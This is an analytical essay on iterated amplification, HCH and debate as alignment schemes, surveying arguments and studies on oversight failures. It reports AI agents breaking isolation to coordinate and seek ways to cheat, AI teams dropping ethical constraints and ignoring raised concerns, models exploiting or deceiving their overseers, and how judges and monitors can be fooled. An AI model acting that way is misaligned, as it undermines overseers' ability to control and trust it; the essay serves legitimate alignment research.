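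Training on approval has a similar problem. Joe Collman describes it for debate in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, though he thinks it affects any system whose training depends on human approval. A judge who cares about consequences will choose the verdict that does the most good by her own values. Suppose the debaters are asked what 2 + 2 is. One says "4". The other describes a practical way to reduce the risk of human extinction and argues that rewarding this answer would be best for the world. The judge's instructions may tell her to pick the best answer to the question, but she has a lot to gain by ignoring them.

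A reader objected that the judge could use the advice and still mark "4" as correct. But her verdict is also a training signal, so if she wants more advice of this kind, she has a reason to reward it even after reading it.

Collman expects the change to be gradual. The debaters would first clarify the question, then adjust it, generalise it and add to it, and eventually ignore it. This could start soon after the system became better than its users at choosing the next question. He is more than 99 percent confident that the problem arises with perfect debaters and a judge who cares about consequences. He is about 70 percent sure that he hasn't overlooked a trivial fix and that developers can't safely ignore the problem in practice.

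None of the remedies he considers is very satisfying. Developers could choose a judge who believes in following rules whatever the consequences, but a skilled debater might change her mind, and few people would want a system to reason with such rigid values. Developers could throw away the winning answer and use only the verdict for training, but the judge would still have the same reason to reward useful advice. Restricting answers to "yes" and "no" should work in practice, but it would also stop the system from telling the bakery's owner that she had asked the wrong question.

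Collman is more cautious about applying the argument to amplification. Arguments about human motives may not carry over if the process begins with a corrigible assistant. One explanation of Christiano's agenda says that readers should picture such assistants inside HCH instead of people. Developers would then need direct evidence that the assistant is corrigible, since they could not infer it from the character of someone they know.

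### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed that advanced AI should aim for coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and could correct their biases. This goal describes a result rather than a procedure like HCH.

On full reflection, the owner might want to spend her savings on training as a teacher, but nobody can consult the better-informed owner to find out. An auditor could in principle read the questions and answers in a tree and confirm that H followed the procedure, but H could follow it perfectly and still produce an answer that the owner would reject on reflection.

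HCH copies a person along with the biases that extrapolation is supposed to remove. Suppose each copy of H reduces the return that her helper reports by a tenth, as a precaution. After nine levels, an estimate of 7 percent has fallen to 2.7 percent, and the savings account, at 3 percent, looks like the better choice even if the owner won't need the money for thirty years. A copy of H could notice this and correct it, but the definition of HCH doesn't guarantee that one will. HCH also starts from H, who may not be the owner whose volition would be extrapolated. In that case, the owner's wishes affect the answer only through what H knows about them.

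### Values in unfamiliar situations

Christiano's approach leaves people to keep working out what they want, and assumes they will do it well. Dai has written about "human safety problems", meaning that people may have some of the faults researchers worry about in AI systems. For example, values that serve people well in familiar situations may fail in new ones.

People's values developed within a limited range of experience, and the questions in a huge tree would go far outside it. Their values may fail there, much as a model that finds bone tumours in one hospital's X-rays by relying on a slight difference in colour can fail when another hospital's machine produces different colours. Words can also change what people are trying to achieve. Political ideologies have persuaded many people to abandon their earlier goals and fight for new ones, sometimes with the help of a single book.

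The philosopher who defended HCH proposed choosing H carefully, keeping her in her research frame of mind, and warning her about arguments meant to change her values. Developers could also give her rules, such as declining to answer political questions. A second commenter asked whether this meant giving up on moral and social progress while science advanced rapidly. The philosopher said that it did for now, because people reason so badly about politics that they should wait for a later generation of AI to help. But even managing the owner's savings raises political questions, such as whether her fund should hold shares in arms manufacturers. If H may not consider that question, the fund's existing policy stays in place.

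Christiano acknowledged a related risk in his exchange with Dai. If AI helps less with moral questions than with others, moral progress may slow relative to other kinds. He was aiming for a system that could discuss this risk coherently with people, and that could admit ignorance or hand a question to another process. Dai replied that the system would need a fair amount of philosophical competence to know when to admit ignorance or hand a question over.

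Christiano also sees a danger that corrigibility doesn't address. He told Filan that he would be scared to learn that people would reach different views of what is good with AI than without it, and that he wouldn't know which views were right. Once people's values had changed, they would be happy with the new ones, and nobody unaffected would be left to point out that something had gone wrong. A corrigible assistant could serve its owner faithfully even while years of conversation with it changed what she wanted.

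### Whose values a group carries

The usual advice is to choose an H who shares "our" goals, but any one person's values will differ in some respects from those of the people who rely on her. A tree of her copies therefore won't fully share those people's values either. One way to address this is to employ many people with different views. In practice, H would probably be a group anyway, with software and outside advisers.

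Suppose three workers are deciding whether the owner should buy a fund. They agree that she should buy it only if it is safe enough for her and she would approve of the companies it holds.

| | Safe enough? | Would the owner approve? | Should she buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the workers vote on the whole question, they reject the fund by two to one. If someone splits the question and has them vote on each part, both parts pass by two to one, so the owner buys the fund. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma. Each worker's opinions are the same in both cases, so the result depends on whoever decides whether to split the question.

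The problem remains when each task goes to one worker chosen at random. The owner buys the fund one time in three if that worker judges the whole question, but four times in nine if two separately chosen workers judge the parts. A model trained on such answers learns a mixture of views that may not match anyone's considered opinion, and its outputs don't show where the workers disagreed. Developers could keep the disagreement visible by having the workers report it to the owner, who can answer for herself whether she would approve of the companies.

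A public body, such as a parliament or a citizens' panel, could give the people the system affects a say in its values. But it couldn't realistically answer a million fifteen-minute questions, so it would have to agree on principles and leave others to apply them. A principle such as "respect the customer's ethical wishes" would make it harder for H to drop tobacco shares because of her own views. H would still have to work out what those wishes were and which subquestions to ask about them.

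The public and the user may also want different things. If the owner asks for tobacco shares and the public principles forbid them, H can't obey both. Yudkowsky proposed his ideal for humanity as a whole and wanted the system to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. HCH has no equivalent rule for combining different people's wishes. Christiano's corrigibility is towards a particular user, so H has a clear answer for most of the owner's choices about her own savings. H has much less guidance when a choice mainly affects other people, such as the neighbours of a factory her fund is about to finance.

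## Whether a group of well-meaning people acts well as a whole

Many people who trust a tree of good people have a simple argument in mind:

1. Every member of the group is aligned, meaning that she is trying to do what the user wants.
2. The group consists only of its members.
3. Therefore the group is aligned.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Every worker in an office can weigh less than 100 kilograms while the staff together weigh more. Some properties do carry over from members to the group, such as being in Paris. Ana, Ben and Chloe all meant well, but by voting on parts of a question they bought the owner a fund that two of them thought she shouldn't buy. Anyone who uses the argument needs a reason to think that alignment carries over as location does.

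### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection at length in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He had pressed Christiano to describe what the group would look like before training compressed it into a model. Yudkowsky recalls Christiano describing people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody understanding the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

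The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room gives sensible answers in Chinese. Searle argued that since the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese even though the man can't, but he warns that if the room orders dinner in Chinese, the man has no way to make it order what he likes. In the same way, a worker's good intentions affect only what she understands. When the group understands something that none of its members do, her intentions have no obvious way to influence what the group does with it.

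As a test case, Yudkowsky asked how the workers could ever invent Hessian-free optimization. This method trains neural networks using information about how the slope of the error changes in different directions, without writing out the Hessian, the enormous table that contains this information. The workers are copies of someone who knows arithmetic and is bright enough to learn algebra by the end of the day, when her time runs out. Yudkowsky picked this method because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to use it. Second derivatives at least resemble acceleration, but a person who didn't know calculus would be unlikely to think of a comparison for Hessian-free optimization.

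He could see the group succeeding only if its members ran a program that did the thinking, as the workers in Hubinger's proofs run a Turing machine without knowing what it is for. Yudkowsky compares such a worker to an immortal dog trained to do the job. Letting the worker break the rules when something looks wrong doesn't help, because she can't recognise what is wrong.

Christiano needs there to be another way, where the work builds up in a form that short-lived workers can still follow. Yudkowsky doubted that such a way exists, and he was even less sure that it would work with less capable people. He wasn't certain that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

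His other example is a neural network that plays Go somewhat better if it runs for longer. Someone might train a second network to imitate the first after 100 steps, run the new one for another 200, and repeat. The player would improve only until it reached the limits of the original network's way of thinking, because no outside score measures whether a move was good. Christiano agreed that amplification works no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He didn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each has very little time. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. But developers need a huge number of training examples, so they can't give each worker a month.

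### The missing premise

Christiano agreed that these were real difficulties for his proposal, but he had never claimed that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He replied that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, where some process searches for whatever scores best by a standard that differs from what people want. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without creating one, and then repeat.

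The two innocent questions about the owner's savings, which ended with a plan to withhold her statements, accidentally created a process of this kind. Christiano also worries about habits that spread through the group. If workers copy useful notes into the questions they send down the tree, then over a million tasks the most common notes will be the ones workers are most likely to copy, which may not be the most useful. A note that ends "include this in every question" has an advantage, even if nobody wrote it with bad intentions. Christiano fears that, with enough copying and variation, such patterns could come to pursue goals of their own. He thinks developers can probably deal with this by applying the same protections to groups as to individuals.

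Yudkowsky described a worse case, in which the group searches for outputs that its own members approve of. He expects a powerful search to find ways of manipulating them, because people aren't secure systems. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization "and then we're back to square one". He also told Wei Dai that a giant organization of aligned agents can be unaligned, and so can one aligned person who carries out a long enough computation.

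The argument therefore needs the further premise that the way the members split and combine their work never creates an optimization process that works against the user. The conclusion follows with this premise, but the members' good intentions don't guarantee that the premise is true, because a worker can set off such a process while doing her best to help. Christiano says H will have to do more than be sensible, because she must know which kinds of optimization cause trouble and avoid setting them off. He thinks an unusually paranoid person might manage this today, but he expects it to go well mainly because he expects researchers to make progress on the theory.

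The premise has to hold in every round. Christiano hopes to argue by induction that if one model is aligned, the next will be too. Dai took this to mean that alignment alone might be lost over successive rounds, while alignment plus some unknown X, which neither of them identified, would be preserved. Christiano saw two ways to address this. Developers could require more of each member, as Dai suggested, or change how the members work together.

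By the end of the exchange, Christiano thought they mainly disagreed about how far people can divide up mental work. He suggested settling it by finding simple tasks on which their expectations differed and running the experiment.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Two recent papers give formal counterexamples to the original argument. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) describes two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal separately but can reach it together. Suppose one assistant at the bakery can read customers' home addresses but can't publish anything, and another can publish on the website but can't read customer records. They can publish the addresses only by working together. The paper's smallest example needs three capabilities and a rule that two of them together produce the third. A safety check that considers one capability at a time will miss this combination.

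*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. The paper constructs two numbered families of agents, each of which is safe alone on every input. A pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when their numbers match, so safety is not compositional. Developers can check the whole system as one bigger agent, but the work grows quickly with the number of agents. In one setting where a single agent's behaviour settles within N steps, the paper's limit for n agents is Nⁿ, so three agents may need a billion steps if N is 1,000.

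These proofs rule out a guarantee, but they can't show how often real groups go wrong. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested this with copies of a language model. They gave twelve tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 working alone and to teams of copies with different roles. In each task, a business goal conflicted with good conduct. In one, a regional bank wanted to grow and increase its profits, which can tempt a lender to discriminate. In another, a news site wanted more views, and false stories attracted the most.

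On average, the teams did better than single copies on the business goals and worse on ethics. In most tasks, the researchers judged ethics by Anthropic's published principles for the model. Single copies refused the job more often, which explained part of the gap, but most of it remained when the researchers left refusals out. People who rated 74 of the business proposals without knowing where they came from gave the teams an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics, against 0.72 for the single copies.

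The transcripts suggest why. Managers split up the work, and copies with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to drop any constraint that their instructions didn't mention. When some copies with broader roles raised ethical concerns by email, the others ignored them and then stopped including them in emails. In the software tasks, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved a colleague's work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Varying the size and structure of the teams made little difference.

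With Claude Opus 4.5, a better model, the gap almost disappeared in the business proposals and in a task about treating hospital patients, but it was as large as before in the news task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and good conduct conflict, so the results don't show how common the problem is in ordinary work.

Such results don't strictly refute the original argument either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several studies of groups that behave worse than their members, and points out that none establishes that the members were perfectly aligned. But developers won't have perfectly aligned members either, so evidence about imperfect ones still matters. The loss of constraints is especially relevant to amplification, because H's assistants see only what she puts into each subquestion.

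METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and joined a single unsanctioned effort. They shared information and divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the others.

This is only indirect evidence about groups of people. Copies of one internal model were responsible for most of the activity, according to Ryan Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), and no human staff are that alike. Many of the agents had also started looking for ways to cheat before they found one another, so the group's members were hardly well-meaning. The incident is still relevant to weak HCH, which assumes that workers can't message one another, a restriction developers would have to enforce.

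### Failures by chance

Suppose developers could establish the missing premise, and the only remaining danger is that a member occasionally turns against the user by chance. Say this happens once in a million tasks. In the tree of 1,111,111 tasks that ten subquestions and six rounds produce, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,111,111 ≈ 67%.

If one saboteur is enough to ruin the final answer, two in three answers will be bad, even though each member is extremely reliable. Small groups have the same problem when their members fail more often. In an example from CeSIA, a model misbehaves 1 percent of the time, so a process that combines ten of its decisions fails 9.6 percent of the time.

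Reliability amplification is meant to solve this. In the simplest version, three workers do each task and the majority decides. If each fails independently with probability p, the majority fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p².

For p = 10⁻⁶ this is 3 in a trillion. The chance of at least one bad decision anywhere in the tree falls from 67 percent to about 1 in 300,000, but the group does three times as much work.

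A majority vote works well for arithmetic, where good workers give the same answer. But if three good workers each write a letter to a bakery's supplier, the letters will all differ and none will have a majority. Christiano therefore proposed in 2016 that the workers first talk and each suggest an action. Each worker then approves as many suggestions as she likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

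The difficult case is when one of the three workers has failed, which happens with probability about 3p. If the other two can't tell that worker's suggestion from a good one, the system picks it a third of the time and the overall failure rate is still p. If they always recognise it, only the cases where two or three workers fail remain, and the rate drops to about 3p². If they recognise it half the time, the rate is about p/2. Each repetition of the procedure can then halve the rate again, but triples the number of workers. Ten repetitions would make failures about a thousand times rarer and take 59,049 workers per task.

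Agreement matters even more when a task takes several steps. Each worker may have her own plan, so choosing one worker's first step commits the group to a plan that only she understands. If she fails later, the others can't take over. In Christiano's solution, the workers write a joint plan that any of them could continue. He also points out that some groups can't improve. If 99 out of 100 possible answers are good and the workers who give good answers can't agree on anything, the group can't identify the bad one, and its failure rate stays at 1 percent.

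The workers must also have similar abilities. Christiano says his scheme fails outright against a powerful adversary, because a bad worker who is much cleverer than her colleagues will probably have far more influence on the outcome than they do. Even if they stop her from pushing through a terrible decision, she can support whichever of their two suggestions has a flaw they are unlikely to notice. Any time the workers spend discussing one another's suggestions comes out of their fifteen minutes.

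Amplification makes failures more common and voting makes them rarer, so the overall failure rate falls only if voting has the larger effect. If H and ten assistants each fail with probability p, the group fails with a probability of about 11p. In the best case, a vote among three such groups reduces this to about 3 × (11p)², or 363p², which is lower than p only if p is below 1/363. One round would therefore lower a failure rate of one in a million to about one in 2.8 billion, but it would raise a rate of 1 percent to about 3 percent, and more rounds would raise it further. Distillation can also add failures, so a real system would need to start from a rate lower than 1/363.

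Voting has already let language models complete a very long task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and never places a larger disc on a smaller one. With twenty discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A fresh call to a model worked out each move without seeing the earlier discussion, and the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and competes with one wrong answer, it wins with probability

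1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about a 66 percent chance of at least one mistake in the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of four reduces that chance to about 1 percent. The system made every move correctly using a fairly small model.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Every step has one right move, the researchers knew in advance how to divide the work, and the right answer was more likely than any wrong one. When a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding votes makes it more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues also threw away replies with warning signs such as bad formatting, because they suspected that these replies were more likely to share a mistake.

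### Errors that all the voters share

Suppose one failure in ten has a cause that affects all three voters. In the million-task tree, voting removes nearly all the other failures, but the shared ones still occur once in ten million tasks. The chance that at least one of them spoils the answer is 10.5 percent, and hiring three hundred voters per task would not lower it.

An attack is one possible shared cause, and security amplification is supposed to deal with attacks. But a gap in H's knowledge, which all her copies share, has the same effect without an attacker.

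Shared errors are easy to find in language models, which may carry out most of the work in a real system. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't show which model to trust.

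Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. These figures probably overstate how much the models share a fault. Two sensible forecasters who each give an event a 50 percent chance will always be wrong in the same direction, because the event either happens or doesn't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by measuring how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models. Replacing the voting models with better ones may therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to outvote.

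Training can make this worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which is about AI systems that do safety research, argues that optimization concentrates a system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. If the reviewers punish every error they notice, the system learns to avoid those errors but keeps making the ones they miss.

Even accurate reports can mislead people who combine them as if they were independent. Suppose five reports all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the reports are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If they all rely on the same assumption, and any error comes from that assumption, the chance is 1 in 10. A post version of the paper warns that debate and recursive reward modelling may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

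Human judges also have errors in common. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue that evaluators' biases can produce systematic mistakes in scalable oversight. Their reanalysis of earlier successes suggests that the evaluators did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Planning for a judge who is sometimes wrong

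Geoffrey Irving, then at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for a method that works even when every judge makes the same mistakes. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), he writes H(x) for a person's answer to question x, and M for the procedure that selects questions for people and derives a conclusion from their answers. M can compensate for random mistakes by repeating questions, but if the mistakes are systematic, it has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

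M can't do this for every possible pattern of mistakes, so Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution µ, though nobody knows which ones. In his modified debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob also chooses a test that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions as ones that people get wrong. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with anything he likes.

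One of the tests Bob could choose marks exactly the questions that people actually get wrong, so if Alice can beat every test he is allowed to choose, her argument doesn't depend on those answers being right. Irving concludes that if the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her side would survive any errors within the limit.

Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can mark 100. Alice claims that the supplier usually delivers on time, and people have checked 1,000 deliveries and found 900 on time. Even if Bob changes 100 of these answers, 800 are still on time, so Alice wins. But if she claims that a particular clause waives the exit fee, and the only evidence is a person's reading of the clause, Bob marks that question and she loses.

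Bob's test would have to cover so many questions that nobody could write it out. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate reaches a human judgement, the system asks Cliff whether to reject it and then resets him to his saved state. Bob therefore can't change the test during the debate. The organisers also ask Cliff random questions from µ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff needs to have thought of every useful objection in advance. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually during the debate but isn't sure how, because different branches may raise overlapping questions.

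The choice of µ is a bigger problem. Suppose people are wrong on only 1,000 of a million everyday questions, or 0.1 percent. Debaters trained to win might learn to steer every debate towards those 1,000, and the judges would then be wrong every time. Developers can record which questions come up in debates, but they may not know how common each one is in ordinary life. Whether µ describes debate questions or everyday ones, developers still have to assume that people's errors stay within ε.

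Dai asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that for some questions, a team of experts with more time could provide better answers, which would help if developers also knew µ. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing". Developers would learn how much error a useful system can tolerate, but not how often people are wrong.

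Dai also doubted that many important arguments could survive Bob's test. He imagined a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, with a perfect oracle for such questions in place of the human judge. Bob could mark every question related to this program, because those questions are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her answer without the oracle.

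The bakery's contract has the same problem. The verdict depends on 24 questions about clauses, and Bob can mark all of them and still have 76 left. Developers could stop him by measuring ε over only those 24 questions. But 1 percent of 24 is less than one question, so they would be assuming that people read every clause correctly.

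## When a trained model stands in for the human

All of these schemes need a person's answers, but training takes far more of them than people can give. Suppose distillation needs ten million amplified answers, and each requires three one-minute decisions from H. One person would need 250 years of full-time work to make them. Developers can avoid this by training a second model to predict what H would do and using it in her place for most questions.

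Christiano and colleagues built such a predictor, which they call H′, into their 2018 algorithm. It is separate from M, the assistant that H consults. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a small number of questions with M's help, and the system records every subquestion she asks and every answer she writes.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict her decisions.
3. H′ takes her place and answers many more questions with M's help.
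4. M learns to give the answers that H′ and M reached together.

Anything M learns of H's judgement therefore comes through H′. H′ has an easier task than M because it only needs to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But the right way to do this changes as M improves. The bakery's reader, for example, ignores M while its answers are useless and relies on it once they are good. An H′ trained only on her early decisions would keep ignoring M, so H has to supply new examples throughout training.

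### The 2018 experiments

No person took part in the experiments. Christiano and colleagues wrote an algorithm to play H and tested the scheme on five puzzles.

| Puzzle | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k identical shuffles? | Find where it is halfway, then go the same distance again | 7,000 |
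| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition, then evaluate the variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
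| Wildcard search | What do the values for all codes that match a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

The first puzzle is like following a parcel among 64 people, each of whom always passes to one particular colleague. To find out who has Ana's parcel after 13 passes, H asks M who has it after six. If the answer is Ben, she asks M who would have a parcel six passes after Ben had it, and then looks up whom that person passes to. M may get either answer wrong, but the look-up is always correct.

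M started with problems of size 8 and moved on to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever it could predict at least 85 percent of the amplified answers. It learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while M needed at most 24,000 calls to H. At five minutes per call, a person could answer 24,000 calls in a year of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more.

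The shortest-path puzzle also bears on the worry that HCH may have several solutions. To find the first step from one point to another, H begins by asking M the same question, so the chain of questions may never end. An H who simply copied M's reply would accept any answer. The H in the puzzle also gets a second suggestion, which is sometimes a random neighbouring point. She checks that both suggestions are neighbours, and if they are, she asks M about distances and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. Her checks let the answers improve even though they start out as nonsense. But she can check instantly and without error whether two points are linked, and someone judging whether a contract is fair has few such checks.

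Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way people would do it. They chose puzzles with known answers so that they could measure success, but the scheme is meant for tasks whose answers nobody knows. They also picked the training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often, which designers of a real system would have to arrange for themselves. M learned by copying, but they suspect that many important applications would use rewards.

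Each puzzle has one right answer, so the puzzles couldn't test what happens to a person's values either. The algorithm follows the same few rules every time, but a person has habits she rarely needs. Suppose one contract in 10,000 contains a fee that only the bakery's reader would question. If H′ learns from 7,000 contracts, there is about an even chance that none of them shows her questioning such a fee.

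### Copying her answers or earning her approval

M can learn to copy the amplified answers or to produce answers that the amplified human approves of. Hubinger argues that if training were perfect, copying would lead to HCH, in which every participant is a person, while training on approval would lead to a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model in that tree maximises the approval of a person who consults the previous model. This is the weakness of max-HCH, where the judge's helpers have also learned to please. Showing that the tree is safe would require analysing every one of its models, which Hubinger thinks would be very difficult.

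Training on approval also has advantages. People often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have produced, so a model trained on approval may come up with ideas that no tree of people would. Judging may also teach the model more per answer than copying does. But the model may learn to produce ideas that only sound good. Developers will notice if an idea fails the same day, but if the failure takes ten years to show, approval training will look better than it is until then.

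Hubinger mentions a way to recover HCH, in which H writes her own answer before she sees the model's and bases her approval on how close the two are. This removes the model's incentive to charm her, but it also removes most of the reason for using approval.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, rates oversight schemes by how likely the system in training is to exploit the models that help train it. It rates the risk as high for debate and recursive reward modelling, because the system scores higher if it finds a weakness in the judge. It rates imitative amplification as medium. A copying model has little incentive to exploit its helpers, but they are copies of itself, so it has good information about their weaknesses, and one corrupted answer could spread through the tree. These ratings are the researchers' impressions,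 but they have better evidence that strong models can have serious weaknesses. In 2022 they trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. Their program used less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97 percent of its games against a version that plays better than any person. H′ could likewise predict H very well on ordinary questions and still fail badly on questions selected to fool it.

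### X and only X

Yudkowsky finds the prospect of exact imitation the most interesting part of Christiano's work. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he argues that an exact copy of a person has the same alignment as that person, so the copy would never slip something harmful into an answer if the person never would.

A reward gives no such assurance, because of what Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether it does (X), but it is much harder to test that it doesn't also do something else (Y), such as use the computer's memory chips to send out mobile phone signals. Training on the first test rewards X whether or not the program also does Y. In the bakery's case, a checker could confirm that every statement in a report on two suppliers is true and still miss that the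 order of the facts steers the owner towards one of them. Yudkowsky expects a team that ignores this problem to finish sooner than one that tries to solve it, and he thinks this and similar difficulties could easily add two years to the careful team's work.

If the copy isn't exact, how much of the assurance survives depends on how the copy differs from the original. Yudkowsky would still trust a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller and otherwise identical. He would not trust one whose outputs were merely close to Christiano's by some numerical measure, because a clever adversary can do a lot of harm within a small numerical difference. If developers know only that people can't tell the copy from the original, they have no protection against anything people can't detect. Ordinary training, including the training of H′, produces numerical closeness on the examples the developers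 collected.

Exact imitation is also very hard. Yudkowsky points out that it would be harder to build a Go program whose play scholars couldn't distinguish from a historical master's than one that beat him. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would therefore probably be cleverer than the person, and developers would need to trust that AI before they could use the method meant to make AI trustworthy.

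Yudkowsky recalled one proposal for avoiding this problem. Developers would train a million varied predictors, in the hope that at least one was honest, and ask a real person whenever the predictors disagreed. He estimated that eliminating the dishonest ones could take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day, or about 56,000 working years in total. Christiano guessed that a few samples per bad predictor would be enough, but he had lost confidence in the method for other reasons. He agreed that a system a million times slower than its rivals would be impractical, and thought that even one ten times slower would almost certainly be too slow.

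### Informed oversight

Christiano replied that exact imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he considered it implausible and wasn't counting on it. He expects imperfect copies that "mess up all over the place", and wants to train them so that being less clever doesn't make them less aligned. This takes two steps. The first is informed oversight, in which an overseer cleverer than the model examines an action with some insight into how the model arrived at it. For example, the model might share part of its network with a second model that writes explanations. The overseer could then discover that the report on the two suppliers was worded to influence the owner, which she couldn't have seen from the report alone. The second step is to find the situations where the model is especially likely to behave badly, or to prove that there are none. Christiano said that if either step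 turned out impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

If the overseer rejected every action she couldn't explain, the system would fall behind its competitors, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. Amplification might eventually make her clever enough to understand such an action, but by then the model would be proposing others that she couldn't follow.

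An overseer who can see the model's reasoning may also miss the problem. If the model is planning to deceive her, it has thoughts about deception that she could find. But training may instead have selected a model whose thoughts about some unrelated subject happen to trigger a flaw in her judgement, because answers of that kind scored well. Its reasoning looks innocent because it isn't plotting anything.

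One answer assumes that training is gradual, with no sudden jumps, and that the overseer recognises trouble when she sees it. If developers save a thousand versions of the model as it trains, she can start with the middle one and keep halving the range, find where the trouble began in about ten inspections, and retrain from just before it. The earliest models have no cleverer overseer, so people would have to inspect them with whatever tools they had.

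Hubinger combines the two training methods. M learns by copying the amplified human's answers, and the amplified human also inspects M for signs of deception. She can do this occasionally, or her verdict can become part of the training signal. If it does, training steadily discourages deception from the start, but M may also learn to look harmless to her without being harmless.

### When the human drops out

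Some amplification researchers expect the human to leave the process fairly early. They think H is mostly useful until M learns to split questions properly, after which M can consult itself. Hubinger notes that computing Amp(M) doesn't require a real person every time. M can stand in for H on a fixed share of the questions, or mainly on those where it is confident, and he calls the result "effectively the same".

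Replacing the human H with a trained model M leaves the scheme unchanged only if M makes the decisions she would have made. Developers can check this while H still answers some of the questions. If she answers a random 1 percent of a million questions, they have 10,000 decisions to compare with M's predictions. If she gets only the questions where M has low confidence, she never sees the ones it gets wrong with high confidence.

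Once the human has left completely, her judgement survives only in what the models learned from her. Suppose each new model changes 1 percent of the decisions it inherits. After 50 rounds, about 40 percent of the decisions will have changed at least once, with no new answers from her to reverse the changes. The system would then be like Yudkowsky's Go network, which imitates its own longer deliberations with no outside score. The changes do no harm if they are improvements she would have endorsed, but checking this would require asking her.

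The model would also not learn as she would. Over ten years of reading supply contracts, she would revise her idea of a fair one when she saw which bakeries went bankrupt, while a model trained to predict her first-year judgments would keep applying her original idea. Developers could bring her back at intervals, but they would then need to decide which of her earlier decisions to overrule.

### Models that split the question or argue before a judge

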